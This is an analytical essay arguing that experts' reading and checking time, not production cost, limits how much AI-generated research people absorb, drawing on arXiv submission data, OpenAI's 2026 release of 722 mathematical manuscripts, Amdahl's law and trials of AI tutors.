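# Human reading time as the limit on absorbing AI research

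## The argument that reading time, not writing cost, is the limit

AI systems can now do a good deal of research, write it up as proofs, analyses and draft papers, and explain it to different kinds of reader. DeMillo and Lipton recount in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts at once in October 2026. People still have to read and understand this work, and in most technical subjects few can. Several researchers have therefore concluded that the limit on how much people gain from research will be experts' reading time, and no longer the cost of producing it.

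Writing cost here means the time and money needed to produce a result and write it up. Reading time means the hours experts need to absorb the result, which includes reading the account, working through the argument and checking it. People have absorbed a result once they can use it, question it and build on it.

### Attention as the scarce resource

The idea is much older than AI research tools. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Herbert Simon (1971) explained it by comparing information to rabbits. Rabbits eat lettuce, so whether a place has too many rabbits depends on how much lettuce it has. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

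Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, also argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He used to suggest that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The total alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions.

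Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's example of an organisation that overlooked the limits on reading time. A Foreign Office found that its teletypes fell behind with incoming dispatches during busy periods in world affairs, so it replaced them with much faster line printers. The delay moved from the machines to the officials who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister. Apparently nobody had asked whether they could cope with the larger volume. Simon concluded from such cases that a new information system reduces the load on an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. By that rule, an AI system that reads fifty papers and returns one page reduces the demand on its users' attention, while one that writes fifty papers increases it, however good the papers are.

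Science already has ways to cope with limited reading time. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) describes peer review, authorship norms and grant panels as devices for managing qualified human attention, though it does not claim that anyone designed them for that purpose. In peer review, for instance, a few qualified readers assess a claim so that everyone else can decide whether to spend time on it.

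### Research debt and the price of a good explanation

Olah and Carter (2017) applied the same concern to research in *Research Debt*, an essay in Distill, a machine learning journal devoted to clear explanation. They use the term "interpretive labor" for the effort needed to get an idea across. Either the author does this work by explaining the idea carefully, or readers do it by struggling through a minimal explanation. Research debt builds up when authors keep skipping this work, much as technical debt builds up when programmers take shortcuts that save time now but take more time later.

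Explaining a result well is worth the time because the author explains it once, while every reader has to understand it. Suppose that *N* researchers want to follow one another's work. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own result and *b* hours understanding each of the others, for a total of *a* + *b*(*N* − 1) hours, or roughly *a* + *bN*. Spending more time on the explanation increases *a* but reduces *b*.

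Some invented figures illustrate how strong the effect is. Suppose each researcher has 200 hours a year to write up their own work and read their colleagues'. If a hasty write-up takes 20 hours to write and 10 to read, everyone can follow 18 colleagues. If a careful one takes 60 hours to write and 2 to read, everyone can follow 70. Each author spends 40 more hours, and each of the 70 readers saves 8. Olah's blog posts had over 100,000 readers on average, so saving each reader one second saved nearly 30 hours per post.

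Olah and Carter's remedy was distillation, which means reworking a result to make it easier to understand. They insisted that this is more than polish, because a good explanation often transforms the idea with new concepts or notation. They thought it could take as much effort and insight as the original discovery. They also thought many people wanted to do this work but almost nobody was in a position to, because it offered no career path and colleagues did not count it as a research contribution.

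The later history of the journal Distill shows that good explanations were scarce because they took so much skilled labour. According to Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, each article needed a subject specialist, a visualisation expert and a web developer, and the journal stopped in 2021, largely because of burnout.

Suppose AI systems write careful explanations while taking almost none of researchers' time. In the example, *a* falls to zero and *b* stays at 2, so each researcher can spend all 200 hours reading and follow 100 colleagues instead of 70. This gain happens only once, because the number of results a researcher can follow is now 200 divided by *b*, and only more hours or a smaller *b* can raise it. If each colleague also uses AI to produce ten results a year instead of one, those 100 results are the full output of only 10 colleagues. Olah and Carter observed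 that researchers specialise when following everyone becomes too much work, and on these numbers researchers would have to specialise much further.

### What makes a constraint binding

An input is the binding constraint on an output when more of that input would raise the output and more of the other inputs would not. Suppose a field writes 100 results in a year and its experts have time to read 20. The field absorbs 20, and it would still absorb 20 if AI let it write 1,000. It would absorb 40 if the experts had twice as many hours to read, or if each result took half as long. If the field wrote only 15 results, its experts would read them all, and writing would be the binding constraint.

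Readers can still absorb only 20 results, but with 1,000 to choose from they might find 20 better ones, so abundance could help even if nobody reads any faster. Choosing also takes time, though. If each result takes 50 hours to absorb, the field has 1,000 reading hours in all. Spending a quarter of an hour on each of the 1,000 results to decide which ones deserve attention would use 250 of those hours and leave enough time to absorb only 15.

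A related principle in engineering, Amdahl's law, is that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a project in which literature review and hypothesis generation take 5% of the time. Making those steps a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the idea to the entire economy. They argue that the binding constraint on growth is becoming "human verification bandwidth", people's capacity to validate what AI systems produce, audit the systems' behavior and take responsibility for the outcome. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. The model is theoretical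 and assumes that human checking is slow.

Others also see verification as the bottleneck. The mathematician Terence Tao has said that AI drives the cost of generating ideas to almost zero and leaves people with thousands of theories to verify and evaluate (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*). *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a set of case studies with Google's AI model, likewise predicts that the bottleneck will move from generating ideas to verifying them, and proposes that AI systems help with reviewing.

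If only checking is scarce, a machine that checks reliably could end the shortage. But reading time covers more than checking, because readers also gain an understanding of the result that they can use elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton emphasised this understanding. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising, generalising and reusing its proof. In their view, a certificate of correctness contributes very little to that process.

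### The premises, and what would refute them

Set out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. AI makes research results, and explanations of them, cheap to produce.
2. Absorbing a result takes expert time, which does not shrink in proportion as output grows.
3. The supply of expert hours grows slowly.
4. No substitute for human reading does everything that reading does.

If all four hold, reading time sets how much research people absorb, and people have to choose what to spend it on.

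The most direct evidence that AI can produce research easily comes from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), which reports an experiment by two researchers at Purdue University. They gave groups of AI agents a topic or a field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making correct and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they do not claim that the rest is correct or new. The premise that research is easy to produce could fail if few of the results are sound and original. If a thousand drafts contained only three such results, good research would still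 be hard to obtain, and the field would be short of it as well as of readers.

The premise does not require writing to be free. DeMillo and Lipton put the marginal cost of producing logical arguments at "exactly zero", which is too strong. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that one large mathematical run in 2026 cost several million dollars at list prices. Nor does every researcher report a huge rise in output. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics. It often does in minutes what used to take hours, but it is still bad at other parts of the work. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that finishing a result takes more than producing a proof quickly.

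Because the premise about reading time includes the phrase "in proportion", AI could make reading much faster without refuting it. If output rises tenfold and each result takes half as long to read, the field in the example absorbs 40 results out of 1,000, and reading is still the constraint. To keep absorbing a fifth of all results, its experts would have to read ten times as fast.

Clearer writing and summaries may not remove the limit set by reading time. Karl Deutsch, who discussed Simon's lecture in 1971, described attention as a chain of operations in which a person notices something, keeps track of it, interprets it, decides on a response, carries it out and learns from what happens. Clearer writing speeds up interpretation but helps less with the other steps. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) makes a similar point about AI output, since a researcher has to relate it to the question,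 search it for new assumptions and compare it with the evidence. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) argues that summaries with supporting quotations help people select papers faster but do not replace reading the papers selected. These points rest more on argument than on measurement.

Gusev and Bernal Neira report that, in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, 46% of those who work faster thanks to AI spend over a quarter of the hours they gain checking what it produced. The majority lose a quarter or less, which doesn't suggest that scientists are overwhelmed by review. dynomight accepts that having to understand the mathematics limits the pace, but still expects that things could go "a lot" faster with a human in the loop. For some texts, no plausible speed-up would be enough, such as the roughly 17 million lines of code that make up a claimed proof of the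 Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

The premise about the supply of expert hours looks the safest, since it takes years to train an expert. AI could give researchers more time to read by taking over their writing, but someone who now reads for 10 hours of a 40-hour week could at most quadruple that, and only once, while AI output can keep growing. The supply might even fall, because Catalini and colleagues expect that automating entry-level work will remove the practice through which juniors become experts. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) describes some evidence for this worry, an experiment in which people who had AI assistance while learning a programming library later understood it less well. The premise would be much weaker if AI tutors could train experts several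 times faster than universities do, or if tools let people outside a specialism read its results competently.

Read literally, the premise about substitutes is easy to accept. Heidari and Mohseni explain that a person can acquire knowledge by taking someone's word for it, but understanding requires the person's own grasp. No machine check or reliable source can supply that grasp for a reader. The dispute is over whether human understanding matters. AI systems might read one another's results and build on them, and people might just use the products. Research would then advance without human readers, and reading time would limit only what humans understand.

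Heidari and Mohseni reply that a society which no longer understands its science cannot contest or correct it. But they concede that medicine used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works. Somebody who wants only the cure may find this concession more persuasive than the reply. The premise is strongest where people need to question or extend a result, and weakest where they only need to use it and can test directly whether it works.

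Even if all four premises are true, the argument shows only that the share of research people absorb will fall as output grows, from 20 in 100 to 20 in 1,000 in the example. It does not follow that the other 980 results do any harm. DeMillo and Lipton imply harm when they call the October release "industrial pollution", but that claim requires unread work to take hours away from readers. Yet they also insist that mathematicians have no duty to inspect what a company posts. The more mathematicians feel free to ignore such work, the less of their time it takes.

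### Four ways to treat a result

People do not have enough hours to read everything, so they will accept some results without reading them and ignore others. Suppose an AI system proves that a certain method of routing data through a network never leaves a message stuck. If a network engineer understands the result, she can explain why no message gets stuck, adapt the method to another network and see which changes would break it. If she verifies it without understanding it, she runs the proof through a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a formally written proof follows from the rules of logic, and learns that the guarantee holds but not why. If she trusts it, she installs the method without checking the proof because the laboratory behind it has been right before. If she ignores it, she keeps her old method without forming an opinion on whether the new one works.

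Triage is deciding which results get which treatment. People can decide differently, because one engineer can understand a proof while her colleagues trust her. Heidari and Mohseni regard this as ordinary scientific life. They distinguish it from a situation where nobody understands the result, because her colleagues can still ask her why it holds.

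## How much researchers can read, and whether that is what holds research back

People need to ration their reading only if there is much more to read than they have time for. Researchers have measured how fast people read, how much scientists read in a year, and how quickly the number of papers is growing. OpenAI's October 2026 release also shows what happens when experts try to read a large amount of AI-written research at once.

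### How much one researcher reads

In *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?*, Marc Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with more than 18,000 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 12,000-word paper takes about 50 minutes. Some people read faster, but *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner et al., 2016), a review of research on speed reading, concluded that people who read much faster than normal understand less. Brysbaert's average is for ordinary prose. People read unfamiliar proofs more slowly, so 50 minutes is a minimum for reading a technical paper of that length once.

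Tenopir, King and colleagues (2015), in *Scholarly Article Seeking, Reading, and Use*, surveyed academics at American universities. In 2012 the scientists and social scientists estimated that they read 22 articles a month, or 264 a year, and spent a little over half an hour on each, which adds up to about 140 hours a year. Half an hour is enough to read roughly 7,000 words once at Brysbaert's speed, but it leaves no time to work through an argument. The number of articles read had risen in earlier surveys in the series, which began in 1977, but it stopped rising between 2005 and 2012, while submissions to the preprint server arXiv grew by roughly 80%. The reading figures are self-reported, and arXiv covers only some of the respondents' fields, but reading seems to have reached a limit long before AI could write papers.

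Checking a paper takes much longer than reading it. Publons, which kept records of peer review, reported in its *Global State of Peer Review* (2018) that referees spent a median of five hours on each review. Checking mathematics takes even longer. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that long technical papers can take years to review, though a paper presumably spends much of that time waiting for its referee to start. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, and Scientific American expected experts to need days to vet the answers properly.

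### How fast the number of papers is growing

The best evidence on volume comes from *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon Us?* (2026) by Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post most of their new papers on arXiv, usually before peer review, and its monthly counts go back to 1991. Submissions grew by about 9% a year for three decades, doubling every eight years.

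Contaldi looked for when that growth rate changed. He fitted a steady exponential trend to the counts from 2010 onwards, allowing for seasonal patterns, the number of weekdays in each month and disruption from the pandemic. He then tested a change in growth rate at every possible month and accepted one only if it improved the fit by more than a penalty for the added complexity. He did not use AI-text detection, which is unreliable, and he compared the changes with the release dates of AI models only after locating them.

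He found that growth sped up twice. It first sped up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, because AI research was expanding within computer science. It sped up again between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released models that could carry out long tasks with little supervision, and this increase came mainly from other subjects. The number of papers with no computer science listing has since been 17% above its earlier trend, and in September 2026 arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions.

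The increase differed greatly between fields. The table gives Contaldi's figures for the growth in January-to-September submissions over the same months of the previous year, excluding papers also listed under computer science.

| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% |
| Statistics | 15% | 38% |
| Theoretical particle physics | 4% | 22% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9% | 17% |
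| Astrophysics | 12% | 14% |
| Experimental particle physics | 14% | 11% |
| Quantitative biology | 20% | −3% |

Growth in the number of papers accelerated most, and latest, in mathematics. The field had 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 in September 2026. Two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in distinct authors, so a few people submitting many papers to the archive cannot account for it. Single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049.

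Contaldi cannot tell which papers involved AI or whether they are any good, and he acknowledges that some unrelated change in theoretical fields could have produced the same pattern. Authors' statements about their AI use partly support his explanation. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credit AI with a substantial contribution to the research. But submissions in August were 79% higher than a year earlier, so about 40% of that month's papers exceeded what normal growth would have produced. Either many authors used AI without mentioning it, or something else also contributed to the increase.

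Contaldi's own paper shows how little time some research now takes. An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in 3.75 hours, while he directed it through about 60 interactions. He thinks the same work would otherwise have taken him at least a week.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on GitHub on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model produced them, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The release therefore contains fewer separate discoveries than manuscripts.

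The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters that people should treat this as unverified until others can repeat it (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The three-hour average excludes failed attempts. If those also took three hours each, and each family solved one problem, then each family took about 32 hours of computing, which is still very little for a problem that may have been open for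 decades.

One of the claimed results rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, across a strip of the plane. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but far stronger than anything mathematicians had proved. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, collects expert reactions, including Alex Kontorovich's remark that a person who had done this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The work of multiplying large matrices grows as a power of their size, and another claimed result lowers that exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25.

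OpenAI supplied machine-checkable Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That is about 303 proofs if each manuscript counts as one main result, close to Lee's figure of 300. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes a much lower count from The Economist, which found that only 127 papers came with such proofs. On any of these counts, more than half of the manuscripts depended on human checking.

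The first errors appeared within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is not an error rate, because experts had not yet examined most of the rest. thezvi points out that plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and argues that they would have found many more if the checking had been poor. This argument is reasonable for the famous results, which many people tried to read, but much weaker for manuscripts that nobody has opened or can follow.

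Several experts could not follow the papers they opened. A senior colleague of Lee's found that one of his favourite problems had been solved, but he thought the paper was so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Others found explanations that made no sense and results that people had already proved, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. But the quality varied. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work, and Jared Lichtman of Stanford counted "dozens" of results of a remarkable standard.

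OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and promised clearer exposition in future releases. Some of the difficulty in reading them therefore came from poor writing, which could improve, rather than from the mathematics.

### How long the release would take to read

At an assumed 12,000 words each, the 722 manuscripts contain about 8.7 million words. One person reading at 238 words a minute would need about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to read them once without pausing to think.

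An earlier release suggests the assumption is about right for a typical AI-written result. Quartz (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in a 249-page manuscript. That is about 25 pages per result, or 12,000 words at 480 words a page. But The Week reports that many of the October papers are over 100 pages long. If a quarter of them had 100 pages and the rest had 25, reading them all once would take over 1,000 hours.

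Refereeing the manuscripts would take far longer. At the median of five hours per review, one report on each would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. This estimate is surely too low, because the median covers all subjects and includes many short papers.

A later case shows how badly reading speed predicts the time needed. In late October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous mathematical foundation for a theory that physicists already use. The proof has 1,147 pages, and at 480 words a page, someone could read it through once in about 39 hours. Yet OpenAI kept it private while a committee of five physicists considered it, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

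No single person has to read everything, and deciding what to skip was much quicker than reading. Some academics spent nearly an hour going through the table of contents and the abstracts, according to *« De la pure folie »* (2026). That is about ten seconds per family. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writes in *Slopocalypse* that he scrolled through long lists and tried a couple of papers before realising he had seen only a fraction of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty in number theory and found seven that seemed relevant. At the median rate, refereeing all 30 would take 150 hours, and refereeing only those seven would take 35.

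The release is not very large compared with the normal flow of papers. Its 722 manuscripts amount to about 9% of the mathematics papers that arXiv received in September. Mathematicians could probably absorb the best of one such release over a year or two, but they would struggle if one came every month or if the ordinary flow of papers doubled again.

### Whether reading is what limits progress

A shortage of reading time does not prove that reading is the binding constraint, since something else may be holding research back more.

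Reading does seem to have been the limit after OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September. Two months later, mathematicians were still trying to follow it, even though a Lean proof had given them reason to think it worth the effort. More qualified readers might have helped, but more papers from OpenAI would not have. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the October release expected a similar delay, saying that publication was the start of a process and that people would need time to understand the work and fit it into existing knowledge (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased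 AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026)).

Within about a day, though, Kontorovich and other mathematicians understood what the strongest results stated and why they mattered. A number theorist who needs only the statement about the zeta function can start working out its consequences at once if she is willing to trust it. Researchers need the months of reading only if they want to question the proof or use its methods.

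Older evidence suggests that a growing literature overloads its readers. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers each year, its citations became more concentrated on already famous papers. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published about 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less likely to become widely cited or to displace older work. Chu and Evans suggested that overloaded readers fall back on well-known papers, leaving new ideas too little attention to catch on.

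This fits the argument about reading time and makes it more worrying, because it implies that extra papers can reduce the attention good new ones receive. But citations measure recognition, not understanding, and a large field may change slowly for other reasons, such as researchers having already made the easier discoveries.

Software offers a more recent test, since AI increased the output of code before it increased the output of papers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) found that the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other programmers review, doubled. If reviewers had been the bottleneck, they should have accepted a smaller share of the changes or let more bad ones through. Instead, the share accepted and the share later undone both stayed about the same. So reviewers accepted roughly twice as many changes, with no visible loss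 of quality.

This is the clearest evidence against the idea that human reading sets the pace, but it may not carry over fully to research. Programmers can run automated tests and accept a change without studying every line, and they undo a change only when somebody notices a problem. Reviewers may also have read each change less carefully, in which case the programmers gradually came to understand less of their own code. The figures do show that accepted output can double when people have a way to check it besides reading.

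Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase correspondingly. Something between writing code and releasing a product held output back, and it might have been review, but it could equally have been testing, design decisions or coordination. The result for downloads fits least well with the argument that reading time is the limit, because users don't read the code of the programs they install. They may not have wanted more software. Similarly, some AI-written research may go unread because few people care about the question it answers, and giving experts more time would not change that.

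### Experiments, computing power and the choice of problems

In many sciences, reading is not the main limit because AI still cannot produce results easily. In Contaldi's figures, growth in theoretical particle physics papers jumped in 2026 while growth in experimental ones slowed slightly, even though the two groups go to the same conferences and depend on similar funding. Measured against the earlier trend, the two groups look more alike, but the trend for experimental papers is noisy. An AI system can finish a theoretical calculation, but an experimental paper has to wait for a detector to collect data. The difference was not due to who had adopted the tools fastest. In the only survey Contaldi could find, mathematicians used a popular AI coding agent the least.

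Robots may loosen this limit. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a system that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them and ran those experiments with laboratory robotics. But yeast still takes time to grow, and researchers running a clinical trial still have to follow patients over time. In these fields, doubling the hours experts spend reading would do little to speed up discovery. The argument about reading time applies mainly to mathematics, theory and other work that AI can complete without physical experiments.

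Computing power also limits some of that work, though much less than one might expect. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the ten solutions published in August at roughly $2,000, or $200 each, which is the cost of two hours of reading by an expert whose time costs $100 an hour. The estimate excludes writing the manuscripts and formalising the proofs. The hardest problems may cost vastly more. According to Information Age, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas and then spent some $15 million on computing to find its solution. OpenAI denied the allegations. Computing power could therefore remain the main limit on a few famous problems, while reading time limits what happens to the hundreds of cheaper results.

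The choice of problems is harder to dismiss as a limit on research. OpenAI's 4,000 problems were useful because mathematicians already cared about so many of them, and King thinks people are still better than machines at telling which questions are important. The supply of good problems could also shrink. The Week reports that some mathematicians no longer state open conjectures at the end of their papers, because they do not want AI systems to collect them. But several mathematicians thought some questions in the October release were too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have come up with, and suspected that the model had generated them itself.

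Even if machines learn to pose problems, somebody has to decide which answers are worth having. Woit complains that solving well-known problems is only a proxy for the new understanding mathematicians want. To judge whether a problem will lead to understanding, a person has to know the field well, and people learn a field largely by reading. A lack of reading time may therefore be part of the reason good problems are scarce.

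### More readers and finer specialisation

In the past, when the scientific literature grew too large for anyone to follow, universities trained more scientists and each covered a narrower area. If mathematics doubles in size, perhaps its number of specialists can double too, and each would read no more than before.

Contaldi's data seem at first to support this hope. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of distinct authors of mathematics papers rose from 8,267 to 13,536, while the number of papers more than doubled. If every paper needs two five-hour reviews and each month's authors share the work equally, the load per author rises only 27%, from 4.8 hours to 6.1. If the September 2025 authors had to review all the September 2026 papers, the load would rise to 9.9 hours each.

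The second calculation is probably closer to the truth. No university can train 5,000 mathematicians in a year, so most of the additional authors must be existing mathematicians who now publish more often, or people from outside the field who can write a paper with AI. Mathematicians who publish more often add no reading time, and outsiders who needed AI to write a proof may not be able to referee one. Contaldi could not check this, because arXiv does not record career stage. He reports that doctoral admissions at major American research universities fell by 15% for autumn 2026, chiefly because of cuts in federal research funding. Growth in the number of qualified readers may therefore slow while the output of papers accelerates.

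Training also takes longer as knowledge accumulates. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Jones, argues that each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, and that people respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower area and working in teams. Data on American inventors fit this argument: their age at first patent was rising by more than half a year per decade, they had become more specialised, and their teams had grown. If AI moves the frontier forward faster, the burden of knowledge should increase, unless AI also makes the material easier to learn.

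Specialisation is only a partial answer, for the reason Jones gives. A specialist has less to read but depends on other specialists for everything outside her area, and somebody has to combine what they know. Contaldi, however, found authors moving towards working alone. Perhaps AI now supplies the knowledge that a co-author used to bring. If so, losing the co-author also means losing a reader, because co-authors normally check one another's work before anybody else sees it.

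When a field grows, its researchers do not necessarily spread their attention more evenly. Chu and Evans found that citations were more concentrated in large fields than in small ones, even though the large fields presumably had more researchers as well as more papers.

Narrow specialists also miss connections between fields. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked fish oil to changes in blood viscosity, while another linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold. He proposed fish oil as a treatment for the syndrome, though no published paper had connected the two. King cites this as evidence that the literature contains hypotheses nobody has noticed, because no person can read all the relevant papers. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil did help some patients. AI systems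 can search for such connections on a far larger scale, which reduces the harm from narrow specialisation. But they will propose many connections for each one that proves correct, and people who understand both fields will have to decide which ones justify a trial.

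## Whether AI-written explanations reduce the time a reader needs

Universities cannot quickly train many more experts, but AI might help existing experts absorb each result in less time. The argument's second premise is that these savings will not keep pace with research output. Testing that premise means working out how much a good explanation can shorten each part of absorbing a result.

### What readers spend their time on

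Suppose a mathematician wants to use a new theorem in her own research. She has to find the paper, decide that it is worth reading, and work out what the notation means and which steps the author skipped. If the proof relies on a theory she doesn't know, she has to learn it. Then she tries the idea on small cases and reconstructs steps until she sees why the theorem holds. She also checks that the proof is correct and connects it with what she already knows, perhaps by noticing that the same method would answer a question of her own.

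The table breaks down the 50 hours it took to absorb one result in the earlier example. The split is invented, because nobody seems to have measured how researchers divide this time.

| Part of absorption | Hours | What a better text can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the result | 2 | State plainly what is new and who might need it |
| Decoding the text | 10 | Define terms where they occur and fill in skipped steps |
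| Learning prerequisites | 18 | Teach only the theory that this proof uses |
| Working through the idea | 12 | Offer examples, though the reader still has to think them through |
| Checking it | 5 | Make each step explicit, though the reader still has to test it |
| Connecting it with what one knows | 3 | Mention likely links, without knowing what this reader is working on |

A better text helps mainly with finding, decoding and prerequisites, which take 30 of the 50 hours. The reader spends most of the other 20 thinking. In *Fast math/slow math*, Antieau (2026) lists reading a single paper over several months among his favourite experiences as a mathematician. Reading through a typical paper once takes about an hour, so decoding prose cannot account for much of those months.

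Distillation can sometimes reduce the thinking a reader has to do, as well as the reading. James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in 1865 as twenty equations, and about two decades later Oliver Heaviside rewrote it as the four that students now learn. Solving a problem with Heaviside's version takes fewer steps. An AI system that only makes a paper's sentences easier to read will not reduce the thinking in the same way.

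### The largest possible saving

Amdahl's law, the engineering principle from earlier, gives the limit. Suppose explanations affect a fraction *f* of the time a result takes and make that part *s* times faster. The reader then absorbs results faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *s* becomes, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. In the table *f* is 0.6, so an explanation could make the reader at most 2.5 times as fast, cutting the 50 hours to 20. That would happen only if the 30 hours spent finding the paper, decoding it and learning all the prerequisites fell to zero. If AI halved those 30 hours instead, the total would fall to 35 and the reader would be about 1.4 times as fast.

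dynomight explains the same point with a journey from London to Rome. Even if planes flew ten times faster, the traveller would still have to get to the airport and wait to board. If the flight takes two and a half hours of a seven-hour trip, the faster plane saves only two and a quarter.

The limit depends heavily on *f*. If explanations affected only 30% of a reader's time, the reader could become at most about 1.4 times as fast, compared with ten times at 90%. A rough idea of the lower end comes from dynomight's own estimate of being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI. A gain that large is possible only if the steps AI speeds up used to take at least a third of the time. But those steps include proving and writing as well as reading, so *f* for reading alone could be higher or lower.

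In the field from the earlier example, cutting reading time by a factor of 2.5 would let the experts absorb 50 results a year instead of 20, which is still only 5% of the 1,000 produced.

The calculation assumes that the remaining parts take no longer than before. They might take longer if readers cannot rely on the explanation and have to check it as well as the proof. An explanation that saves 15 hours of decoding and study but adds 10 hours of checking reduces the total only from 50 hours to 45.

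### Trials of AI tutors

The best evidence for large time savings comes from teaching. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Each student studied one randomly assigned topic at home with a GPT-4 tutor and another in a class where students solved problems together with help from instructors.

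Students took a short test before and after each lesson. The median score was 2.75 beforehand, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson. The class lasted an hour, and the median student spent 49 minutes with the AI tutor. On these medians, students learned 2.3 times as much from the AI tutor in about four-fifths of the time. This was a demanding comparison because the class used active learning, which usually teaches more than lectures do.

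The students gained about 2.9 times as much per minute with the tutor. If the mathematician in the 50-hour example learned her prerequisites 2.9 times as fast, they would take about 6 hours instead of 18. The whole result would then take about 38 hours instead of 50, so she would be only 1.3 times as fast overall.

The gain might be smaller for someone reading a new proof. Kestin and his colleagues gave the tutor step-by-step solutions that instructors had written and told it to reveal one step at a time. The lessons covered physics that people had understood for generations, whereas nobody has written such an answer key for a new proof. The students also took the test right after the lesson, so their scores show little about whether they could use the material months later.

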